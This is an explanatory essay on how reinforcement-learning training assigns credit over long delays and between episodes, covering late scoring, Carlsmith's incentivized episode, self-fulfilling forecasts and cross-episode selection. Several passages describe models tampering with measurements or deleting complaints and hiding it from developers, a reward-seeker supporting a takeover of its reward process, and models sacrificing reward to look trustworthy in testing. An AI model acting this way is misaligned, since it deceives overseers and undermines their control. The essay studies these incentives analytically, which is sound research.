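Accurate predictions are hard to learn. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary PPO critics by sampling different actions from the same point in a task and playing each one out several times. When that point was far from the end of the task, the critics ranked the actions little better than chance. The new method therefore gives its success predictions less weight when they are no better than always guessing the average success rate. It also credits each action with a share of the later changes in the prediction. Without that share, the success rate on a set of everyday app tasks fell from 49% to 31%, which was worse than the 44% the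 method achieved with no credit from success predictions. The division in the table therefore depends on having a good predictor.

Jiang and colleagues use hindsight instead of a critic. Their method converts each action and its situation into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, so two wordings of the same search query count as nearly the same action. It then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful runs. If an agent takes the key and walks past the door, GRPO makes taking the key less likely. Jiang and colleagues' method can still reinforce taking the key, because successful runs often include it. The extra calculation added about 0.8% to training time.

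Both groups trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Task | GRPO | PPO | With step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Household chores (ALFWorld) | 77.6% | 80.4% | 97.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Elementary science (ScienceWorld) | 49.1% | 24.0% | 66.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.1% | 68.7% | 83.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions that require searching, average of seven sets | 39.5% | 40.5% | 44.1% |
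| Jiang and colleagues | Crafting items in a text game (TextCraft) | 87% | 89% | 93% |

The gains over GRPO are substantial, but Liu and colleagues' lead over the best other method that divides credit by step was much smaller, between 2 and 4 percentage points on the first three tasks. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) lists a GRPO score of 83.3% on the same household chores with the same model, nearly 6 points above the figure in the table.

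Their own method measures how much more likely an action becomes under the model once the model is given the outcome. They caution that this reflects an action's relevance to the outcome, not its causal contribution. The distinction matters for any method based on hindsight. If an agent checks its pocket before most successful attempts at the door, the check will look useful even if it makes no difference.

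These methods estimate the credit for an early action without changing how much that action depends on later ones, so they should make both useful and harmful chains easier to learn. In the programming task from *MONA*, trivial tests raise the chance that the model's code will pass, so an accurate predictor of success would assign credit for writing them.

### Recommending videos so that users return

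Short-video apps combine a long delay with many decisions by the same system. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a recommender trained on whether and how soon users come back. A session starts when the user opens the app, and the system then makes a series of recommendations. The reward for a return visit can arrive only after the session ends, perhaps hours or days later.

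Suppose a session contains ten videos and the user returns the next day. A cooking clip may help if the next few videos are varied, but bore the user if they are all about cooking. The first recommendation then has a chain length of up to 9. If its return also includes rewards from the next two ten-video sessions, the chain length can reach 29. The podcast recommendations that McDonald and colleagues studied in *Impatient Bandits* (2023) had a chain length of 0, although their full reward took two months to arrive.

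The reward is noisy because people return to an app for many reasons unrelated to its recommendations. The retention system therefore predicts when each user will come back and uses the prediction to reduce the noise. This makes the evidence useful both from someone who usually opens the app every eight hours and from someone who opens it every two days. The system also uses immediate reactions to videos as rewards, so it doesn't have to learn from returns alone.

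In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Ziru Liu, Zhenghai Xue and colleagues (2024) treat the user's return as a measure of satisfaction with the whole session and pass credit back to each recommended item without discounting.

Whether keeping the user becomes a subgoal depends on whether the system's decisions can affect how long the user stays. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) models a user's activity over several months, but assumes a fixed daily chance that the user leaves, whatever the app recommends. The system can then gain by improving what people listen to, but not by making them stay longer. In a system trained on retention, recommendations do affect whether the user comes back, and each return gives the system another session in which to earn rewards. The user's return is then a means to later rewards as well as a reward itself.

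## One action chosen for its distant effects

An action with a chain length of 0 can still have consequences weeks later, and training can select the action because of those consequences. A policy that makes one decision is therefore not always short-sighted.

Suppose the sales agent sends each customer a single email on 1 March and chooses between two wordings. The first promises delivery within a week, which the firm seldom manages. It wins orders from 20% of customers within two days, but most of them tire of waiting and cancel, so only 8% of all customers still have an order at the end of the month. The second gives the true delivery date. It wins orders from 15% of customers, and 14% of all customers still have one at the end of the month.

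The accounts department sends its report to the trainer on 31 March. If the agent chooses the wordings equally often and the report lists everyone who signed, the log-odds of the false promise rise by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.00125 per email. If the report lists only orders that still stand, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.0015 per email, and the agent learns to give the true date instead. The reward takes 30 days to arrive in both cases and no later decision matters in either, so the difference comes from what the report lists.

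### Aiming and planning

The table adds a negotiation that runs through the whole of March.

| Task | Wait for the reward | Last event that should affect it | Chain length of the opening message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, scored on signatures | 30 days | Day 2 | 0 |
| One email, scored on orders that still stand | 30 days | Day 30 | 0 |
| Forty messages, scored on orders that still stand | 30 days | Day 30 | Up to 39 |

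If the trainer scores standing orders, what happens to the sale in the last 28 days determines which wording training selects. If it scores signatures, those days are only a reporting lag.

An agent *aims* at an outcome if it chooses an action for its effect on that outcome. It *plans*, in the sense used here, if it chooses an action partly for what it will itself do later. To aim at the end of March, the sales agent has to anticipate how a customer will react when the van doesn't come. When it plans a negotiation, it also has to anticipate its own replies. The agent that picks a variety of wheat and then leaves the field alone can aim five months ahead without planning. An ordinary election forecaster predicts a distant event but does neither, because its forecast has no effect on the vote.

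The reward alone can't establish that the agent gives true delivery dates because of their effect on cancellations. It would earn the same reward if it gave them out of habit.

People also disagree about whether an agent has a long-term goal if its only action is to write a plan for others. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Ben Edelman argues that a system that writes plans for long-term profit has a long-term goal even if it acts only briefly, because the plan succeeds or fails by its long-term results. The researcher who proposed the example calls the goal short-term, since a trainer could teach the system to imitate good human plans without waiting to see how any plan turned out. Edelman grants that a system rewarded for *predicted* results might be a middle case, though he thinks it is closer to a long-term agent. In this report's terms, an agent that writes a plan for someone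 else to carry out can aim for results years away with a chain length of 0.

### The incentivized episode

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* of an action as the period after it whose outcomes training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update during training could depend on anything later. For an action taken in the middle of June, it is at most two weeks. The period is often much shorter, since many trainers look only at a program's test results or a customer's first reply.

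Carlsmith uses a causal criterion for the length of the incentivized episode. If a model's action at time 1 leads to some number of gold coins at time 5, and the trainer applies an update at time 6 that depends on that number, the incentivized episode extends to time 5, however many actions the model takes in between. The single email scored on standing orders therefore has an incentivized episode of 30 days, while a thousand-move video game that ends within a minute may have one of a minute.

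In one of Carlsmith's examples, the incentivized episode is a full calendar month, so updates penalise the model for ignoring what its actions cause up to a month later. A reward-seeker trained like this would have an incentive to support or join an effort to seize control of the reward process, as long as the effort paid off within the month. It need not lead that effort, and its support could be a single action. An effort that needed six weeks would gain it nothing. Carlsmith also emphasises how far a month is from an unlimited horizon, since no training process on Earth can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. (He suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, but that is a claim about how models generalise.)

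His causal test also complicates the case of reporting lags. The sale is settled when the customer signs on 3 March, but the record of it can change until the accounts department sends it on the 31st. If the agent's email persuades a clerk to enter the order twice, the reward doubles, and training reinforces the email. A reporting lag avoids selecting for effects further ahead only if nobody can alter the record during the lag. A trainer could ensure this by saving a sealed copy on the day the customer signs.

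Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out predicted results. A supervisor might estimate at time 2 how many coins an action will bring by time 5, and apply an update at time 3. Even if the estimate were perfect, making the update the same as one based on the actual coins, Carlsmith would count the episode as ending before time 5, because the coins themselves did not cause the update. The overseer's approval in *MONA* works this way, so it can direct an agent towards distant results within a very short incentivized episode.

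A trainer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year can't easily wait a year after every attempt, so the trainer can instead reward actions that look likely to raise the year's profit. But the model may then learn to impress the evaluator. The evaluator may also miss side effects. Carlsmith imagines one who can tell that a company is likely to succeed in three years but can't tell whether it will harm other people in the process. A reward calculated after three years could take that harm into account.

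### Scoring short episodes late

A trainer can also base a reward on a prediction and revise it once the facts are known. In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra expects this to be normal practice. Even if episodes last only an hour on average for Alex, a hypothetical AI from an essay she published in 2022, she expects its developer to compute their rewards as long after the fact as possible, because this would make Alex better at long-range planning. This wouldn't have to slow training down, because the developer could give a best-guess reward immediately and edit it whenever more information came in.

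The arithmetic is simple if the policy has changed little in the meantime. Let $g$ be the gradient for the action, $r_0$ the first guess and $r_1$ the corrected reward. The trainer applies one update at once and another when the news arrives:

$$\alpha(r_0 - b)\,g + \alpha(r_1 - r_0)\,g = \alpha(r_1 - b)\,g$$

The first guess cancels out, so the two updates add up to what the trainer would have applied after waiting for $r_1$. In the sales example, the trainer could add 1 for a signature on 3 March and subtract 1 for a cancellation on the 25th. If the policy has changed a lot by then, the second update needs the same importance weights as any other late reward.

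One commenter suggested that people update against an action when they discover it was a mistake, which seemed different from editing an old reward. Cotra replied that the two have functionally the same effect. In both cases the trainer responds to something they noticed long after the action, so the update still pushes the model to optimize for the longer run.

The commenter accepted this and described the result as a lower discount rate. Strictly, late scoring changes which events go into the reward and leaves the discount factor γ alone, which can be 1 throughout. A distant event has no weight in a reward fixed after an hour, whatever the value of γ, but it can determine whether training strengthens the action if the reward is fixed after six months.

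Scoring an action late can train an agent to choose actions for their distant effects, but it doesn't necessarily teach the agent to plan its own later actions. Suppose Alex writes a program in one hour, and the developer scores that hour's work six months later by whether the program still works. If human engineers maintain the program, none of Alex's later decisions affect the score. If Alex maintains it, the value of the original code depends on how well Alex repairs it, and the causal chain can include hundreds of Alex's decisions. Writing clear, simple code might then matter less if Alex is skilled enough to repair almost any program.

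It is less clear how dangerous late scoring would be. Peter McCluskey, replying to Cotra, wondered whether it might cause Alex to care about outcomes months in the future, and thought this was fairly close to what a major danger would require. The commenter who had brought up the discount rate was not convinced that Alex would end up valuing anything worse than a long-term version of making people happy. Neither had experimental evidence. The update equation supports Cotra's claim that late scoring selects for later effects, but it doesn't establish what kind of goal a model would acquire as a result.

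### Tampering that the trainer finds later

Developers also have an incentive to go back and correct rewards when they discover that a model has cheated. Edelman co-wrote an essay in 2022 arguing that AI's main advantage would be in tasks whose results people can judge quickly. A critic responded by describing how training for such tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write good code. The developer runs the model's code, monitors the computing resources it uses and reads what users report in the first hour. Training on these results favours good code, but also code that falsifies the measurements or deletes the complaints. Weeks later the developer notices the tampering, perhaps because users have stopped coming back, labels those cases as bad and trains the model on them. The model could learn not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only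 the kinds of tampering that the developer would later discover.

In an invented example, honest code gets an average reward of 0.7 and undetected tampering gets 1, but the developer changes the reward to −1 when it finds tampering. Clumsy tampering that the developer finds half the time averages 0, so training removes it. Tampering that it finds only 5% of the time averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is more than honest code gets, so training favors it. Honest code gets the highest average reward only if the developer finds more than 15% of even the best-hidden tampering. If the developer changes the reward to −9 instead, finding more than 3% is enough.

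Writing the code is still one action, but to go unnoticed for three months, the code has to pass the checks the developer makes at the end of that time. Training therefore selects for effects over the whole three months, although the developer wanted only good code for today. The critic compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the intended pattern. This selection could happen even without direct reinforcement of hidden tampering. If 95% of systems had short-term goals and tampered whenever it benefited them, and 5% had long-term goals and held back, a developer who discarded every system caught tampering would keep the 5%.

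Edelman's main objection was that businesses would have to ignore this concern. He thought that was unlikely unless AI systems were extremely good at hiding what they did, because otherwise people would notice some of the damage and become alarmed. He also thought the outcome depended on who suffers the harm. Climate change is hard to stop because emitters suffer almost none of the harm from their emissions. He thought a company that uses a badly behaved AI is more like one with a badly behaved employee or careless accounts, problems that companies go to considerable trouble to avoid.

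The critic agreed that tampering would probably cost companies money, but expected that they could remove any problem common enough to matter by training a competent model a little more. If so, companies make the late corrections because tampering costs them money. Edelman's objection is a good reason to expect companies to notice tampering, but a weaker reason to expect their response to teach honesty, because that depends on how much of the remaining tampering they can find.

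Edelman's co-author proposed a more direct remedy, in which companies would use separate systems to write, test and deploy code, and judge each by a simple measure such as how quickly a website loads. They could also stop updating a model on the results of the code it has in use. Late discoveries would then have no influence on the model, so the incentivized episode would end before they were made. But the developer would lose reliable information about which code lasts. The critic pointed out that a testing system rewarded for finding serious problems might exaggerate them, and that a developer who later trained it on those exaggerations would bring the long-term incentive back.

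### How much a single action can do

The danger is limited if a single action can't bring much about. Redwood Research argues that disempowering humans is a good way for a model to earn reward only if its episode contains enough actions to carry it out, or if the model colludes across episodes. A model that receives its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to manage it in time, while one that regards its entire deployment as one episode has a much better chance. Redwood Research considers a takeover nearly impossible for a model that cares only about the return on its current action, unless its other actions help.

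Such help is hard to arrange in theory. If a series of actions captured the reward system, the model taking the last ones would control it and would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones. At each step, the model would also prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to other steps. But Redwood Research calls arguments that rely on this difficulty "very fragile". Once in control, the model could reward every earlier action while giving up almost nothing, so caring about them even slightly would be enough to make it do so.

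The argument applies much more strongly to taking over the world than to getting an undeserved reward. Redwood Research itself imagines a model that finds a bug and overwrites its current reward, which might take one command. Lindner similarly concedes in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) that, under the one-step training in *MONA*, the agent can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step.

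Counting actions is also misleading when the action starts another process. The sales agent could write a program to correspond with the customer for three weeks, then do nothing more itself. The program's rules are then fixed, so the chain length is 0, but the agent had to prepare for every reply in advance. If the program sends ten messages and each can get one of two replies, a complete script needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 messages, whereas an agent that waits for each reply writes ten. General rules can shorten the script, but they may fail when a customer asks something unexpected. One action can therefore replace a long series most easily when conditions are predictable, as with a scheduled command to delete a log every night, which could run for years.

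An agent that instructs other agents doesn't face this limit, because those agents can respond to events as they occur. If they are separate systems rather than copies trained by the same reward, a single instruction can start months of competent work with a chain length of 0. The loan application experiment in *MONA*, which used a frozen copy, is small-scale evidence that training can exploit this, although the copy made only one decision and made it immediately. With many capable agents, the instruction's effects would depend on their permissions and on whether they refuse or report harmful requests.

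A person can also carry out the later steps. Suppose the agent sends one message to a manager, who must take ten steps to do what it wants. If each step has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed 35% of the time. If the agent could follow up and prevent half of the failures at each step, that would rise to 60%. Following up helps, but a single message can still be effective, and the manager may already have the access and authority that the agent lacks.

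Training can reinforce such a message only if the manager's work affects the reward before the trainer finalizes it, and does so often enough to stand out from the noise. These conditions are hard for a rare, elaborate scheme to meet but easy for ordinary persuasion, such as getting a customer to sign. Redwood Research's argument is therefore more convincing for agents that would have to do all the work themselves than for those that can hand it to capable people or machines.

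### Forecasts that help bring about the event

A forecast is normally a single action that doesn't influence the outcome, but a published forecast can affect what people do. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun gives the example of a public election forecast that changes how people vote. A model rewarded for accuracy may then have an incentive to make forecasts that come true because it made them.

In a longer example, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that it can't risk slowing down alone, so it speeds up. The forecast comes true mainly because the companies read it.

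A simpler case shows how the reward can favour this. Suppose customers read a forecast of whether a furniture supplier will go bankrupt this year, and take their business elsewhere if the risk looks high. If the forecast is $p$, the true probability of bankruptcy becomes

$$q = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since it makes the probability 50%, and its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the probability 90%, and a forecast of 0% makes it 10%. Both have an average score of 0.10. The model therefore does best by pushing events to either extreme, and it gets the same reward whether it ruins the supplier or saves it.

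A weaker influence can still distort the forecast. If the probability of failure is 0.4 + 0.4$p$, the calibrated forecast is about 67%, with an average score of 0.222. A forecast of 100% gets a better average score, 0.200, even though the supplier then fails only 80% of the time.

The forecast influences events over the rest of the year, but its chain length is 0 because the model doesn't have to make any later decisions to benefit. Training reinforces this influence only if the forecasts affect events during training. Most forecasting projects use questions that have already resolved, so no forecast can change the answer, and the best policy is to predict it. The same is true of live questions if nobody outside the training system sees or acts on the forecasts.

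Arun mentions two proposed remedies for forecasts that people will read. Developers could ask what would happen in a world without the forecasting system, or build a model that ignores the effect of its predictions on people's behaviour. He notes that both have problems.

Arun expects the problem to become much harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts. Suppose the model that forecasts the supplier's bankruptcy also places orders for a large customer. After forecasting 100%, it can cancel those orders, making the bankruptcy more likely. The value of the forecast now depends on the model's later decisions, so the model has a reason to plan those decisions as well as to choose the forecast for its effects. A developer could prevent this by using the model only for forecasts, but Arun notes that this could severely limit its usefulness if there is much time between forecasts.

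## Influence between separately rewarded episodes

The sales agent sends ten emails a day, so by the time it learns whether one email led to an order, it has written about 210 more. Each email has its own customer and its own reward, but customers talk to one another. If a false delivery promise wins an order in March and damages the firm's reputation by April, that email has changed the situation in which later ones start. Whether training teaches the agent to consider an email's effects on later ones depends on which rewards the trainer credits to that email.

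### A button that harms the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents with short horizons, illustrates the problem with a button. Pressing it adds 1 to the reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. Over many episodes, an agent that always presses the button averages −9 per episode, while one that never presses it averages 0.

Let $a_n$ be 1 if the agent presses in episode $n$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that episode is

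$$R_n = a_n - 10\,a_{n-1}$$

If the trainer credits each episode only with its own reward, the second term averages out of the update, as a baseline does, because it is already fixed when the agent acts. This leaves only the +1 for pressing. If the agent presses half the time and α is 0.1, the log-odds of pressing rise by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 per episode.

At that step size, a policy that presses the button 10% of the time would need about 270 episodes to reach 90%, and its average reward would fall from −0.9 to −8.1 over those episodes. A baseline that tracks recent rewards would fall too, so training would keep reinforcing button presses.

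If the return also includes the next episode's reward, weighted by γ, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10γ, so training favours not pressing it when γ is above 0.1.

Carlsmith uses a similar example to separate the incentivized episode from what he calls the *intuitive episode*, the natural-seeming unit that a designer calls an episode. Policy gradients can keep the two the same even when an agent can trade reward now for reward later, but he warns against assuming they match. For example, a language model learning to predict text is scored on one token at a time, yet its training also rewards internal computation that helps with later tokens.

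*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different worry, that an agent that wants reward only in the current episode might still not press the button. It could reason that the previous episode's agent thinks the same way, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. It would then expect a reward of 0 if it refrains and 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses. A commenter on the essay expects policy-gradient training to work against this reasoning, and the calculation above supports the commenter. The update compares pressing with refraining after the predecessor's choice is settled, so an agent that acted on the argument would lose 1 each time. Training can correct the reasoning only if episodes affect one another during training. If the agent never meets a button there, its reward is the same however it would have reasoned.

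### Selecting whole learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test of this kind and found that a second layer of selection could reverse the result. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
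| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and it was trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0. An agent trained this way should defect, and it almost always did.

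They then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changed the learning rates. It scored each learner only on the last round of the interval. Cooperation became common, especially with short intervals and large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners), even though the inner training was still fully myopic in steps.

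Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when the outer loop selected on the score from a single round. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy also earns ½, but the original now faces its own earlier defection and earns −½. One round later both earn −½ while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop selects against defectors. Because a learner's score depends on what it did in the previous round, selecting on the current score also selects on past behaviour.

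Optimising reward over a longer period can have the same effect more directly. The researchers replaced the population with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of rewards over the last T steps. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating loses ½ in each of those steps and gains 1 in all but the first, a net difference of T/2 − 1. This is negative at T = 1 and grows with T. In the experiment, cooperation appeared only when T was above 1.

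In a second test, the learner guessed two random numbers at each step. Both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be easier to predict at the next step, but guessing that high raised its expected squared error on the second number by at least 0.25. Ordinary training kept the second guess near zero, while population-based training often raised it.

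### A one-step learner that cooperated anyway

Some learners cooperated without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward the learner has received when taking that action.

That average mixes rounds that began differently. Suppose that, for each action, a share $q$ of its rounds came after a round with the same action. Defection then averages −½$q$ + ½(1 − $q$) = ½ − $q$, and cooperation averages −(1 − $q$) = $q$ − 1. Cooperation has the higher average when $q$ is above ¾, even though defecting would have earned ½ more in any given round. A learner that tends to repeat its actions can therefore credit its present action with reward that came from its previous one. The policy-gradient update avoids this error because it compares the actions available at the same moment.

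In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning settled into cooperating most of the time, with estimates near −0.07 for both actions. Some of this cooperation remained after 50,000 steps. The other runs settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The researchers had set the first state to "cooperated" and given the learner an invented memory of defecting and earning −½. Without help of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee one-step behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation from Q-learning in general.

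### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they swap copies at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to enter that copy gets the benefit. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers a learner's relative score.

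In most settings, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. In every Q-learning run with swapping, the learners came to defect.

Context swapping did little to reduce drift in a simulated news site, where recommendations changed both what readers liked and which readers came back. This was probably because the copies of the site became so different that a policy suited to one no longer suited another. Population-based training with 20 learners made predictions more accurate, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy.

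These learners were tiny, and replacing a fifth of 1,000 large language models every few steps would be prohibitively expensive. But researchers can still test them the same way, by giving the agent a chance to sacrifice present reward for later reward and checking whether the whole training process, including any selection between models, teaches it to do so.

### Four links between episodes

Training and deploying a language model can connect its episodes in several ways. Any of these connections can let one episode influence another, but only some also pass credit between episodes.

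| Link | Does a later episode's reward credit the earlier action? |
|---|---|
| A later run reads notes or memory from an earlier one | No, if each run has its own reward |
| The trainer pools one reward over many transcripts | Yes, for every action in those transcripts |
| A developer chooses between model versions by months of results | Only through the version as a whole |
| One copy affects an outcome credited to another copy | No, the copy that helped gets no credit for it |

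### A note written on day 1

Suppose that on day 1 the sales agent learns that a customer's loading dock is closed on Fridays. It can write a note about this, but the extra time lowers that day's reward by 0.02. On day 10, a fresh run with no other memory of the customer has to arrange a delivery. It reads the note with probability $u$, and succeeds 70% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

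With separate rewards, writing the note lowers the day-1 run's reward by 0.02, however useful the note turns out to be. If both runs share one reward, writing the note changes that reward by 0.2$u$ − 0.02.

| | Value of the note if later runs read it 10% of the time | Value if they read it 90% of the time | Chain length of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Pooled reward | 0 | +0.16 | At least 1 |

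As with the key and the door, the note receives more credit under pooled reward as later runs get better at using it, and the causal chain now spans both runs. Pooling does not change the nine days between the runs, but the trainer must wait until day 10 to finish the day-1 update.

Separate rewards can also teach an agent to look for notes but stop writing them. The day-10 run gets credit for reading a useful note, so training strengthens the habit of reading notes. It would gradually remove any habit of writing them that the model began with.

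Pooling also brings back the credit assignment problem. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent paper on training a model to write long-term memory, explains that irrelevant memory entries then share the final score with useful ones. It describes an earlier system, MemAgent, that spreads a single final reward in this way over all the conversations in which it reads a long document.

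Their own method divides a history into chunks of about ten turns and trains on up to five chunks at a time:

1. Eight attempts start from identical copies of the memory and write entries for every chunk.
2. A separate, frozen model answers questions using each attempt's memory. Some questions test facts from one chunk, and others need facts from several.
3. The trainer traces the facts in a correct answer back to the chunks that supplied them, and compares the eight attempts chunk by chunk.
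4. The memory with the highest total score becomes the starting point for the next group of chunks.

An early entry can thus earn credit for an answer that also needs later chunks, without that credit being split equally among everything the model wrote. The questions also let the trainer reward an entry long before any real user needs it. The trained model averaged 55.49% across four memory systems, against 54.62% for the much larger Claude Opus 5. This narrow lead reflects the whole training method, not just the credit rule.

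Memory can also let one episode influence later ones without a weight update. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, describes a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and change. A note in the store will persist if it leads later copies to preserve or repeat it, regardless of how the run that wrote it was rewarded. The essay compares this to cultural selection and calls current discussion of it speculative.

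### Training on the next attempt's reward

The closest experiments with language models reward an agent on purpose for helping its later attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a small model, Qwen3-4B, try the same task up to three times. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. Their method, LaMer, gives each action a return of

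$$G = g_{\text{this attempt}} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, g_{\text{next}} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, g_{\text{one after}}$$

where each $g$ is the return within one attempt. The default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6, so success two attempts later counts for 36%. The trainer reinforces the reflection according to the next attempt's reward, just as pooling reinforces the day-1 note. Because the attempts share reward, they form one episode in the sense used here, even though each begins from a fresh start.

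The table compares LaMer with the strongest method that trained on single attempts. The figures are success rates within one attempt and within three.

| Task | Single-attempt training, one try | LaMer, one try | Single-attempt training, three tries | LaMer, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
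| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On two tasks the model did worse on the first try and much better by the third, as one would expect if it had learned to use early attempts to gather information. Less practice at first attempts may explain part of the weaker start. Both methods trained on up to 24 attempts per task at each update, but only eight of LaMer's were first attempts.

The reflections mattered a great deal on some tasks. On Sokoban, the model's success rate within three tries was 56.4% when it could see only its reflections, compared with 34.8% when it could see only its earlier attempts. Performance was best with $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ around 0.9 on MineSweeper and around 0.6 on the other two tasks.

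*MAGE* (2026) changes the reward as well as the return. Each attempt earns its improvement over the previous one. Simply added together, the improvements over three attempts come to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

so a poor first attempt would cost nothing if the third went well. (The full method also discounts later attempts.)

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trained a language model across episodes, with only 32,000 tokens of context and no external memory. There is good evidence that a model can learn to give up reward in one attempt for reward in the next when the trainer credits it for doing so. None of that evidence involves long waits, so it doesn't extend to runs that are days apart.

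### Choosing between model versions

A developer might deploy two versions of the sales agent for six months and keep the one with the higher total sales. In the button example, a version that presses 90% of the time averages −8.1 per episode, and one that presses 10% of the time averages −0.9. The developer would keep the second version, although an update after any single episode would favour pressing.

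This is an outer loop, and Carlsmith expects that such loops will often exert much weaker pressure than the updates inside them. In his example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, but the developer makes only one choice. Picking one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, however many months of results the choice is based on, and it doesn't show which of a version's actions helped.

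If both versions kept learning from separately rewarded episodes, each would be pressing most of the time after a few hundred episodes, and little difference would remain between them by the choice at six months. The pressure from that choice is more effective if the developer freezes the versions while they are in use, because their differences then last until the comparison.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers test models before release and discard those that behave badly, which adds a selection pressure separate from reward. A model that gives up some reward to look trustworthy can survive this testing better than one that takes every available reward. As with tampering, which models survive depends on what the developer can detect.

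### Copies that affect one another's results

Suppose one copy of the sales agent sends an offer on 1 March, and the trainer scores the offer three weeks later by whether the order stands. On 10 March the customer asks about delivery, and another copy answers. That copy's only reward is the customer's rating of the answer. A frank answer makes the order 10 percentage points more likely to stand but lowers the expected rating by 0.05.

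The order's reward goes to the copy that made the offer, so training pushes the second copy towards less frank answers. If both copies shared the sum of the two rewards, a frank answer would have a net reward of 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, so training would reinforce it.

The second copy's behaviour still affects the offer. A precise delivery date may be a good selling point if later copies confirm it and a poor one if they are evasive. The answer on 10 March therefore counts towards the offer's chain length, which is now 1. Training fits the offer to the way the model already answers questions, but doesn't teach the model to answer them in a way that saves the sale.

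In this situation, a longer wait can lengthen the causal chain. If the result had arrived on 2 March, no other copy would have had time to affect it. Over three weeks, several copies might deal with the same customer, and each could change how much the wording of the offer matters. A trainer who wants the offer to remain a one-step decision therefore has to prevent other copies from affecting its outcome during the wait, or have a frozen model handle the later conversations with that customer.

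## Which horizon a trained model takes on

A policy update strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, but several policies may earn the same reward in training. Those policies can treat future outcomes very differently on tasks that training left out.

Suppose a developer trains the sales agent only on negotiations that have at most forty messages, end within three weeks and give a single reward at the end. Results that are more messages away are usually also more days away, and every result that affects reward occurs before the negotiation ends. We therefore can't tell from the training data whether the agent has learned to look forty messages ahead, three weeks ahead or to the end of the negotiation.

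### Messages, days and episodes

Two policies could send the same messages in every training negotiation and earn the same reward, even if one considers any result up to forty of the agent's own actions ahead, however many days that takes, and the other considers any result up to three weeks ahead, however many actions that takes. No training update would then favour either policy.

Now the developer gives the agent a one-step task with a three-month outcome. The agent sends one email, and human staff handle everything afterwards. The false delivery promise again wins orders from 20% of customers and the true date from 15%, but cancellations now come in the third month and reduce these shares to 8% and 14%. The trainer will score the email by the orders that still stand after 90 days. The policy with a limit in actions gives the true date, because the outcome is one action away. The policy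 with a limit in days ignores everything after day 21 and makes the false promise.

If the trainer waits 90 days and then applies the reward, the false promise will gradually become rarer under both policies. The difference between the policies matters most when nobody trains on the late result, perhaps because the wait is too long or the model is already in use.

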